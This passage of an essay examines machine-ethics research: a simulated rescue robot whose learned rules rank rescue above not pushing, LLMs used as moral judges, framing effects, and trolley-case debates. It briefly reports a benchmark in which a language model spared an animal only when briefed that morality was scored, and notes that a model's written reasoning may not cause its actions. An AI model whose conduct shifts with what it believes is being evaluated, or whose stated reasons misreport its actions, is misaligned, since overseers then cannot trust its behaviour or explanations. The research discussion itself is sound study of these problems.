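Even the most consistent model in the table changed its preferred outcome in about one dilemma in seven. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, but Gemini 2.0 Flash had a low rate of omission bias and a high rate of action bias. Several of the models are small or old, so these rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

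The dilemmas are also unusually hard. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 dilemmas from five philosophical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and kept those in which at least two standpoints consistently favoured opposite outcomes. In their main group of eight models, omission bias averaged 30 per cent on this selection and about 17 per cent on a random sample of all 657. These cases are still the right ones for testing a moral judge, because ranking duties matters only when they conflict.

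A person could defend answering "no" twice by holding that they must not order a push but have no duty to prevent one. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't make either action or inaction morally better. The bridge robot, however, learns from the first answer to rank the bridge rule above the rescue rule, and from the second to rank them the other way round. If it stores both rankings, it again has a cycle.

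### Can better questions fix the judge?

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of prompting the eight models. Asking them to think step by step reduced average omission bias from 30.0 to 14.0 per cent and raised the share of consistent answers from 63.7 to 71.7 per cent, but action bias rose from 6.2 to 14.3 per cent. Asking for a general moral principle before the answer had a similar but smaller effect on average, although in Llama 3.1 8B it raised omission bias from 49.1 to 89.6 per cent. The other two prompts increased average omission bias, to 40.4 per cent when the models had to argue against their first answer and to 56.7 per cent when they had to imagine the opposite frame.

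These failures need not mean that the models' values are changing. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes the tendency to say "no" to the form of the question and recommends asking each question in several crossed frames. A robot's designers could do this and accept a verdict only if it is the same in every version. That would filter out many contradictory lessons but leave the robot without feedback on some of the cases where it most needs feedback.

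Older models were sensitive to even smaller changes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested them on dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's preferences. The models were accurate across wordings when the case involved no dilemma, which suggests that a language model could teach the robot its individual rules more safely than it could teach their ranking.

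Recent evidence on paraphrases is more encouraging. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five newer models on ten pairs of prompts, each pair describing the same scenario in different words. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs. With only ten pairs, the uncertainty is roughly 20 percentage points either way.

Changing the narrator affects a model's verdict more than changing the wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected 129,156 judgments from four models on variants of 2,939 Reddit dilemmas. In 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. A robot's judge would have to rely on somebody's description of each case, and the pedestrian who fell in would describe it differently from the company that owns the robot.

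Training a model to be more decisive doesn't solve this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a language model with rewards based on its own assessments of its moral arguments. Its answers became more direct, but it accepted the user's framing in 7.5 per cent of cases, up from 5.2. It sided with whichever party told the story in 44.0 per cent of cases, down only slightly from 45.3.

### What the rules gain and what they inherit

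The bridge robot has only two labels, and engineers had to define both. A language model can recognise thousands of morally relevant facts without a separate detector for each. It also lets people correct the robot in plain language. A passer-by could say "You should have let her get off the bridge first", and the model could translate this into (spare, $B$).

The rule layer could use the model's mistaken labels and make the resulting decisions look well reasoned. If the model labels a branch as a drowning person, the explanation "I pushed because someone was drowning" is still logically valid. Explicit facts at least let people compare the label with the camera image.

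Using one model for several jobs removes some of that protection. Suppose the robot's detector and its judge each miss 5 per cent of drowning people. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.25 per cent, so the judge will catch most of the detector's failures. If one model does both jobs from the same images, it may miss the same 5 per cent each time, and the robot will receive no complaint about them.

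The evidence on framing is a reason to limit what the model may decide. It could label scenes and translate people's corrections, with a separate detector as a check, while people approve every new ranking. There are far fewer rankings than actions, and a person can read a ranking such as "rescue comes before not pushing" and reject it before the robot acts on it.

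## What the results show about machine ethics

In the standard dilemma, the reason-based agent pushed 44 people off the bridge, each time on its way to rescue someone else. These pushes resemble the trolley cases that philosophers have debated for decades, but the bridge world differs from those cases in ways that change the moral verdict.

### Pushing as a means and pushing as a side effect

The simulated bridge dilemma differs from Thomson's footbridge case, in which saving the five workmen requires using the heavy man's body. In the simulation, the robot would reach the drowning person at least as fast if nobody were in its way, and Dargasz describes the push as a side effect of the rescue.

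This difference is central to the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic thinkers developed from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. In its usual form, an act that has both a good and a bad effect is permissible only if

- the act is not wrong in itself,
- the agent intends only the good effect,
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

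Many writers add that there must be no less harmful way to achieve the same good.

Shoving the man off the footbridge violates the condition about means. The push on the bridge seems to satisfy it, although one could object that the robot needs the person's square and removes them to get it. Foot discussed a similar case in which a fat man leading a party of potholers gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while flood water rises behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. They might say that they don't intend his death and only want to blast him out of the way. Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to explain where to draw the line. The robot has a better excuse than the potholers, because it can move someone without killing them. In Dargasz's first test with random outcomes, the robot made 761 rescues with 456 pushes, so many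 of those rescues can't have depended on a push.

The 44 pushes are still wrong under the doctrine, because the robot could have achieved the same good with less harm. On that map, it could have waited one step and still saved the drowning person, as the reward-based agent did. Where drowning is a matter of chance, whether a push is acceptable depends on whether the gain in survival justifies the risk to the person on the bridge. The agent's labels include none of these facts.

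| | Footbridge | Passer-by at the switch | Bridge world |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the one person | shoved into the trolley's path | hit by the diverted trolley | knocked out of the robot's way |
| Would the rescue work without them? | no | yes | yes |
| Numbers at stake | one against five | one against five | the labels don't count |
| Is the harm certain? | yes | yes | depends on the map |
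| Can someone still save the one person? | no | no | often |

The agent couldn't distinguish the footbridge case from the bridge dilemma, because its labels describe both as one person on a bridge and others in mortal danger. In the footbridge case, the duty to spare the man requires standing still and the duty to rescue the others requires shoving him, so an agent that ranks rescue first would shove him onto the track. Dargasz considers it an advantage that a learned reason theory applies in every context with the same morally relevant facts, but that helps only if the labels record every difference that matters. These labels would lead the agent to do what nearly everyone Thomson asked thought was wrong.

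The labels also don't record how many people are in danger, so "a person is drowning" is equally true of one person and of five. The reward-based agent ignores numbers too, because its reward for a rescue doesn't depend on how many people were in the water. Designers could add a label such as "at least five people are drowning" and rank only the rule for that label above the bridge rule. Dargasz similarly proposes separate rules for rescuing persons and animals. Her agent would learn to rank them when a judge objects that it saved a nearby animal before a person further away.

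The simulation sets harming someone against failing to help, which was Foot's subject. But the moral judge supplies the answer, so the tests can show only whether the robot learned that answer and acts on it. As it stands, the simulation can't test how a machine weighs one life against five, whether it distinguishes using someone from knocking them aside, or whether it treats diverting an existing threat differently from creating a new one.

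### Obedient, correctly taught, and right

A favourable result for the agent could mean that it obeys its rules, that its rules are the ones its teacher intended, or that its rules are right. The experiments provide good evidence that the agent obeys its rules on the maps it trained on. In the standard dilemma, the number of pushes matched the number of conflicts. But after Dargasz moved the person to the other bridge, the agent pushed 438 people without detecting any conflict, although its rules forbade every push.

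Dargasz displayed the learned reason theory, which contained both rules and the intended ranking. This is also direct evidence that the agent's rules matched the teacher's, but the test was easy. Two rules allow only three results, with either rule ranked first or no ranking at all. Ten rules can be put in more than 3.6 million complete orders, and they form 45 pairs, any of which might need its own correction. The learning algorithm can also produce the intended ranking by accident, which made the test easier still. A judge who ranked the bridge rule first would have made it stricter.

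None of the experiments can show that the rules are right. If the whole series were repeated with the other judge and learning went well, the agent would wait in every conflict and match its teacher just as closely. Both series would count as successes, even though the judges' rankings are opposite. The successor design by Jahn and colleagues has the same limitation. It accepts a human overseer, an expert committee or a specialised set of norms as its moral advisor, and it works the same way whether or not the advisor is right.

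Dargasz accepts most of this. She writes that we could determine conclusively what sound moral reasoning is only if we had access to an ethical ground truth. She also acknowledges that the ranking puts a moral demand ahead of safety, since a safety engineer would insist first on a ban on pushing people.

Dargasz goes too far when she argues that rescue and push totals are the wrong measure of a reason-based agent because using them assumes consequentialism. On her view, the agent behaved no less ethically when a higher chance of drowning reduced its rescues from 761 to 413, because its reasons and their ranking stayed the same. But hardly anyone thinks that results are irrelevant to whether an action is right. People who reject consequentialism deny only that results are all that matters. If failed rescues could never count against the agent, successful ones couldn't count in its favour either.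 Dargasz does allow that bad totals might prompt the judge to reconsider the ranking, so she already treats them as moral evidence.

### Are the agent's actions justifiable?

The argument that the agent's actions are morally justifiable rests on the principle that an action is justifiable if normative reasons sufficiently support it. Dargasz infers that the agent needs a comprehensive, plausibly ranked set of reasons, and that these reasons must consistently guide its actions. She thinks the design guarantees that they do, so only the quality of the reasons remains in question.

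In the 438 pushes, the reasoning produced the right duty but the guard network failed to carry it out, so the design doesn't guarantee that the agent's reasoning will guide its actions. In Baum and colleagues' terms, those pushes were not even internally justified, because they went against the agent's own reasons.

The 44 pushes in the standard dilemma are internally justified, since the agent's ranking required them. But Baum and colleagues use "justifiable" only for external justification, which depends on the reasons that actually exist. In this dilemma, the drowning person will survive a one-step wait, which is a strong reason to let the other person cross first, whether or not anybody knows it. The thesis's main example of a justifiable action therefore probably doesn't meet the 2024 definition.

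Dargasz's appeal to the judge's ignorance of the risks supports a different standard, which asks whether an action was reasonable given the available evidence. If a doctor prescribes the usual drug to a patient with an undetectable allergy, the allergy is a decisive reason against the prescription, but few people would blame the doctor. This evidence-based standard seems right for a robot. It is stricter than internal justification because it counts evidence the robot could have used but ignored. It also obliges designers not to make a robot ignore such evidence. To make the simulation more realistic, Dargasz did not let the agent know how long anyone had been in the water, but a company would not have that excuse if its robot could estimate how long a swimmer would last and was built to disregard the estimate.

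Explaining an action is also different from justifying it, and *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) defends justifiability as a separate idea. Many programs explain opaque systems by constructing a simpler approximation after the fact, which critics dismiss as rationalisation. The reason-based agent's explanations are better than such approximations because its rules select its duty before it acts, but even a true explanation doesn't show that the robot should have pushed.

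### Is the agent trustworthy?

Dargasz starts from the view that a trustworthy person is reliably competent, is consistently willing to do what others trust them to do, and has a suitable motive for doing it. She accepts that machines have no motives in the human sense and keeps only competence and willingness. In her view, the agent is competent because it always takes a drowning person into account, and willing because its design requires it to follow the duties it derives.

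Without a motive, though, willingness adds little to reliability. A bicycle lock that never opens without its key is consistently willing in the same sense. People can reasonably rely on a lock, and they may need nothing more from a delivery robot. But the word "trustworthy" suggests that the robot would act in their interest in an unplanned situation. This robot does whatever its judge trained it to do, and it would have been equally willing to protect packages before people if the judge had trained it that way.

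Baum, Köhl and Schmidt set a more demanding standard in *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them*. They use an imaginary hiring system to argue that a trustworthy machine must do its task for permissible reasons and be able to give explanations that are accurate and easy to grasp. The bridge robot's explanations are easy to grasp, since they consist of two rules and a ranking, but they are accurate only as long as the networks work correctly. On the changed map, the display would have shown a duty not to push anyone while the robot pushed someone. An observer who trusted the display would have been more confident in the robot than one who only watched the bridge. Engineers could reduce this risk by having the robot stop and raise an alarm whenever someone falls after a collision and the robot's record shows no conflict.

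### Is the agent morally robust?

Dargasz extends the technical term "robustness" to morality. A morally robust agent's behaviour changes in morally significant ways only in proportion to morally significant changes in the circumstances. She fears that a reward-based agent would violate this requirement by suddenly switching its behaviour after a one-point rise in the chance of drowning.

This definition creates a problem for every agent with only two options. Suppose a chance rises from 10 to 90 per cent, one point at a time. If a one-point rise is never morally significant, a robust agent may not change its behaviour at any step, so it must do the same thing at 90 per cent as at 10. But the whole rise is clearly significant, so the definition also requires a change. An agent that must either push or wait can't meet both requirements. It could gradually increase the probability that it pushes,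 but few people would want a robot to make this decision at random.

The reason-based agent satisfies only the demand for stability. Dargasz accepts that a morally significant threshold could exist, and her best argument is that people should choose thresholds openly instead of discovering them in the machine's behaviour. That argument supports visible thresholds, not a ranking without any.

Some of the paper's own tests also count against the agent's robustness. The agent began pushing people when the tests changed which bridge, left or right, a person blocked, although this change makes no moral difference. The instability came from the networks that carried out the agent's reasoning, not from the reasoning itself. Because the agent's actions affect the people on the bridge, a claim about moral robustness has to cover the whole machine.

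The comparison with the reward-based agent is less one-sided than the first map suggests. That agent's habit of waiting depends on how long people survive on its training map, which Dargasz calls overfitting, and it could be fatal on other maps. If a person can last only eight steps, and the robot reaches them on move 8 by hurrying but on move 9 by waiting, an agent that still waits lets them drown, while the reason-based agent saves them. Nobody ran this test, which would have shown the benefit of a fixed ranking much better than the standard dilemma did. Dargasz notes that training on maps with varied drowning times might also remove the reward-based agent's habit.

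### Can behaviour reveal a reason?

In the hard case, an agent that ranks rescue first makes the same move as a robot that is only trying to deliver its package, so we can't tell from that case why a robot moves as it does. A better test places the drowning person off to one side, so that rescue and delivery require different moves.

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, tried to infer motives from behaviour more systematically. Their example is someone who volunteers for a charity. A volunteer who wants to impress a date should stop when the date is sent elsewhere, while one who wants to help should carry on for longer as the shifts become more burdensome, though not forever. Researchers test animals in a similar way, such as by requiring increasing effort for each reward until the animal gives up.

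The researchers proposed two criteria for judging whether one agent acts more morally than another. The more moral agent must be less sensitive to rising costs when its action is morally relevant, but it must still adapt to them when its action is morally neutral. The second criterion excludes agents that respond little to costs in any situation.

The researchers built a grid world with a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it. The short agent can reach only the shrubs, succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can't see the colours, so the short one has to show which fruit it needs by trying to pick it. The researchers counted a helping event when the short agent failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped it, and the short agent then ate it. To make helping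 more of a burden, they separated the yellow fruit from the red with a barren desert.

The tall agent's reward included a penalty for being better off than its partner:

$$r'_{\text{tall}} = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}} - \tilde r_{\text{short}},\, 0),$$

where $r_{\text{tall}}$ is the reward for eating, $\tilde r$ is a running total in which older meals gradually count for less, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the running totals are 5 and 1, the tall agent loses 3 points per step when $\beta = 0.75$, and 1 point when $\beta = 0.25$.

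Mao and colleagues trained agents A, B and C with $\beta$ at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, in deserts of up to 15 squares, and tested them in deserts of up to 20. Agent A helped more than B as the desert grew, and C stopped helping once doing so brought any extra penalty. This order matched how strongly the researchers had weighted concern for others in the rewards.

The researchers did not run the morally neutral comparison, so they said they could not yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. A may simply have been inflexible. They thought that if they removed the short agent, the tall ones would probably not detect the difference and would carry on as before.

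The missing comparison also matters because an agent with a strong penalty for being ahead gains less from eating, so it loses less by crossing a desert where it can't eat. A's persistence might therefore reflect this smaller loss as well as a stronger motive. The tall agent can also reduce the penalty just by eating less, which does nothing for its partner.

Both of Dargasz's agents would do very well on the first criterion. The reason-based agent leaves its delivery for any rescue, however long the detour, and the reward-based agent does the same because its ethical weight is large enough. Both also choose efficient routes when they only have a package to deliver, which suggests that they don't generally ignore the length of a route. The two agents would therefore probably get similar marks on the test, although one works from explicit reasons and the other from a sum of rewards. The test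 measures how strongly an agent holds to a kind of behaviour, but provides little information about what produces it.

*HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language models driving a simulated tractor will spend extra fuel to steer around an animal instead of driving over it. The test includes a control with rocks, and its designers excluded one model that failed this control with its reasoning switched off. Under a briefing that mentioned morality, a model spent two units of fuel to spare a pig because a moral agent would do so. Under a neutral briefing, the same model in the same situation described the pig as an obstacle it could flatten without using extra fuel. The model's willingness to spend fuel was real, but it depended on what the model thought it was being scored on, which a test with only one briefing would have missed.

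Julia Haas, a co-author of the fruit experiment, had proposed moral grid worlds in 2020 for a different purpose. She wanted to use reinforcement learning both to study how people value moral considerations and to design machines. In the grid world in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. The task resembles economists' experiments in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Researchers can compare the agent's offers with those people make, but an agent that makes typical human offers may do so only because low offers get rejected.

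Language model researchers now distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits the distinction to Haas and colleagues, who warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

The reason-based agent allows a more direct test, because researchers can change its reasons and observe how it behaves. If they delete the rescue rule, the agent should walk past a drowning person. If they reverse the ranking, it should wait in the hard case. If they change the colour of the package, its behaviour should stay the same. *Artificial Persons* (2026) points to research showing that the reasoning a language model writes down does not always cause its action. It argues that if researchers can find out when a system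 isn't acting from a given reason, they can presumably also find out when it is. Finding this out is much easier with two readable rules than with a large neural network.

Such a test would show that the rule causes the behaviour, but not that the robot cares about anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. The bridge robot surely doesn't either. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues that a machine without these qualities may still be deployed if it can reliably stand in for human moral action, people can correct it and the public can trust it. This is a sensible standard for a delivery robot, but it makes the failures on changed maps more serious, because the robot has no good intentions to make up for unreliable behaviour.

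### Do trolley cases belong in machine ethics?

The dispute over trolley cases has mostly been about self-driving cars. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) argued that programming a car for accidents differs from solving a trolley problem in three ways. One person faces the trolley and considers a few stipulated facts, whereas many people plan a car's behaviour in advance and can consider whatever they think relevant. Trolley cases set aside moral and legal responsibility, which matters a great deal after a real crash. The outcomes in trolley cases are certain, whereas a car's designers must deal with risk.

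The bridge world meets the objection about risk, at least on the maps where pushing and drowning depend on chance. It meets the other two objections less well, because the judge evaluates one situation at a time using only the labels the simulator supplies, and nobody is held responsible for a push or has to compensate the person who fell in.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argued that the assumptions behind a trolley case are hard to reconcile, since the car must be unable to avoid a crash yet have enough control to choose its victim. He also thought that people who use such cases look for a moral answer where a political one may be needed, because people who disagree have to share the same roads. He recommended studying everyday driving situations, which occur on a vast scale.

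The bridge results support testing artificial agents on more than moral dilemmas. Conflicts were rare even in the standard dilemma, and the worst failure happened when nobody was drowning and the robot only had to use the other bridge. Testing only the hard case would have missed this failure. Trolley cases also rule out alternatives that real designers could provide. Dargasz imagines a second robot that can reach the drowning person without pushing anyone. The two robots should then coordinate, which removes the dilemma.

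LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objected to using dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark needs correct answers, and philosophers invented these cases to probe intuitions and principles where the correct answer is disputed. Surveys can show which answer people prefer, but giving the popular answer doesn't make a machine ethical. The bridge tests have the same limit because they measure agreement with a judge.

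Keeling (2020), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defended trolley cases against several objections, including that they will never happen. He argued that they can help identify the moral principles that should govern vehicles, even if no vehicle ever faces one. Similarly, physicists learn about gravity from objects falling in a vacuum, although hardly anything outside a laboratory falls in one.

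This is a good defence of carefully constructed cases. The comparison works only if the cases differ in one respect at a time, as Thomson's do when she replaces the switch with a shove. Researchers could do this in the bridge world by building two maps with the same risks, one where the person blocks the robot's path and one where the robot can save the swimmer only by using that person's body, for instance as something to hold on to. An agent that acted identically on both would have no principle against using people. The test would be useful even without agreement on the right answer, because it would show which distinctions the machine makes.

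The people who teach these machines may also act differently in a real dilemma than in an imagined one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that a painful but non-lethal electric shock was about to hit a cage of five mice, and that they could press a button to send it to a cage with one mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants didn't know that. About 84 per cent pressed the button, compared with 66 per cent of people who only imagined the situation said they would. Participants' answers to a set of hypothetical dilemmas also failed to predict what they did in front of the real cages.

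A moral judge may therefore correct an agent differently when watching small figures on a grid than when standing beside a river. The experiment doesn't show which corrections would be better, since people under pressure may see what matters more clearly or may panic. It also involved brief pain to mice, which is very different from people drowning. But a robot that has accurately learned a judge's verdicts in a simulation may still surprise that judge on a real bridge, so designers should collect some of the feedback in realistic trials before they settle the ranking.

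### Questions for the next moral machine

Readers can put the following questions to any published claim that a machine behaves morally:

1. What would a machine with no moral component have done in the same situations? If it would have made the same moves, the test says nothing about morality.
2. Who decided which answers were correct? If the machine's teacher also marked the test, a perfect score shows only successful teaching.
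3. Which moral differences disappear before the machine makes its choice? It can't respond to numbers, risks or alternatives that its inputs leave out.
4. Could it have achieved the same good with less harm? The comparison should include an agent that waits.
5. Does its behaviour change when someone removes the reason it gives, and stay the same when they alter something irrelevant, such as the wording of the briefing?
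6. How does it behave on an ordinary day in a slightly different place?
7. How many separately trained machines did the researchers test, and did they report the worst one?
8. Which result would they have accepted as evidence against their claim?
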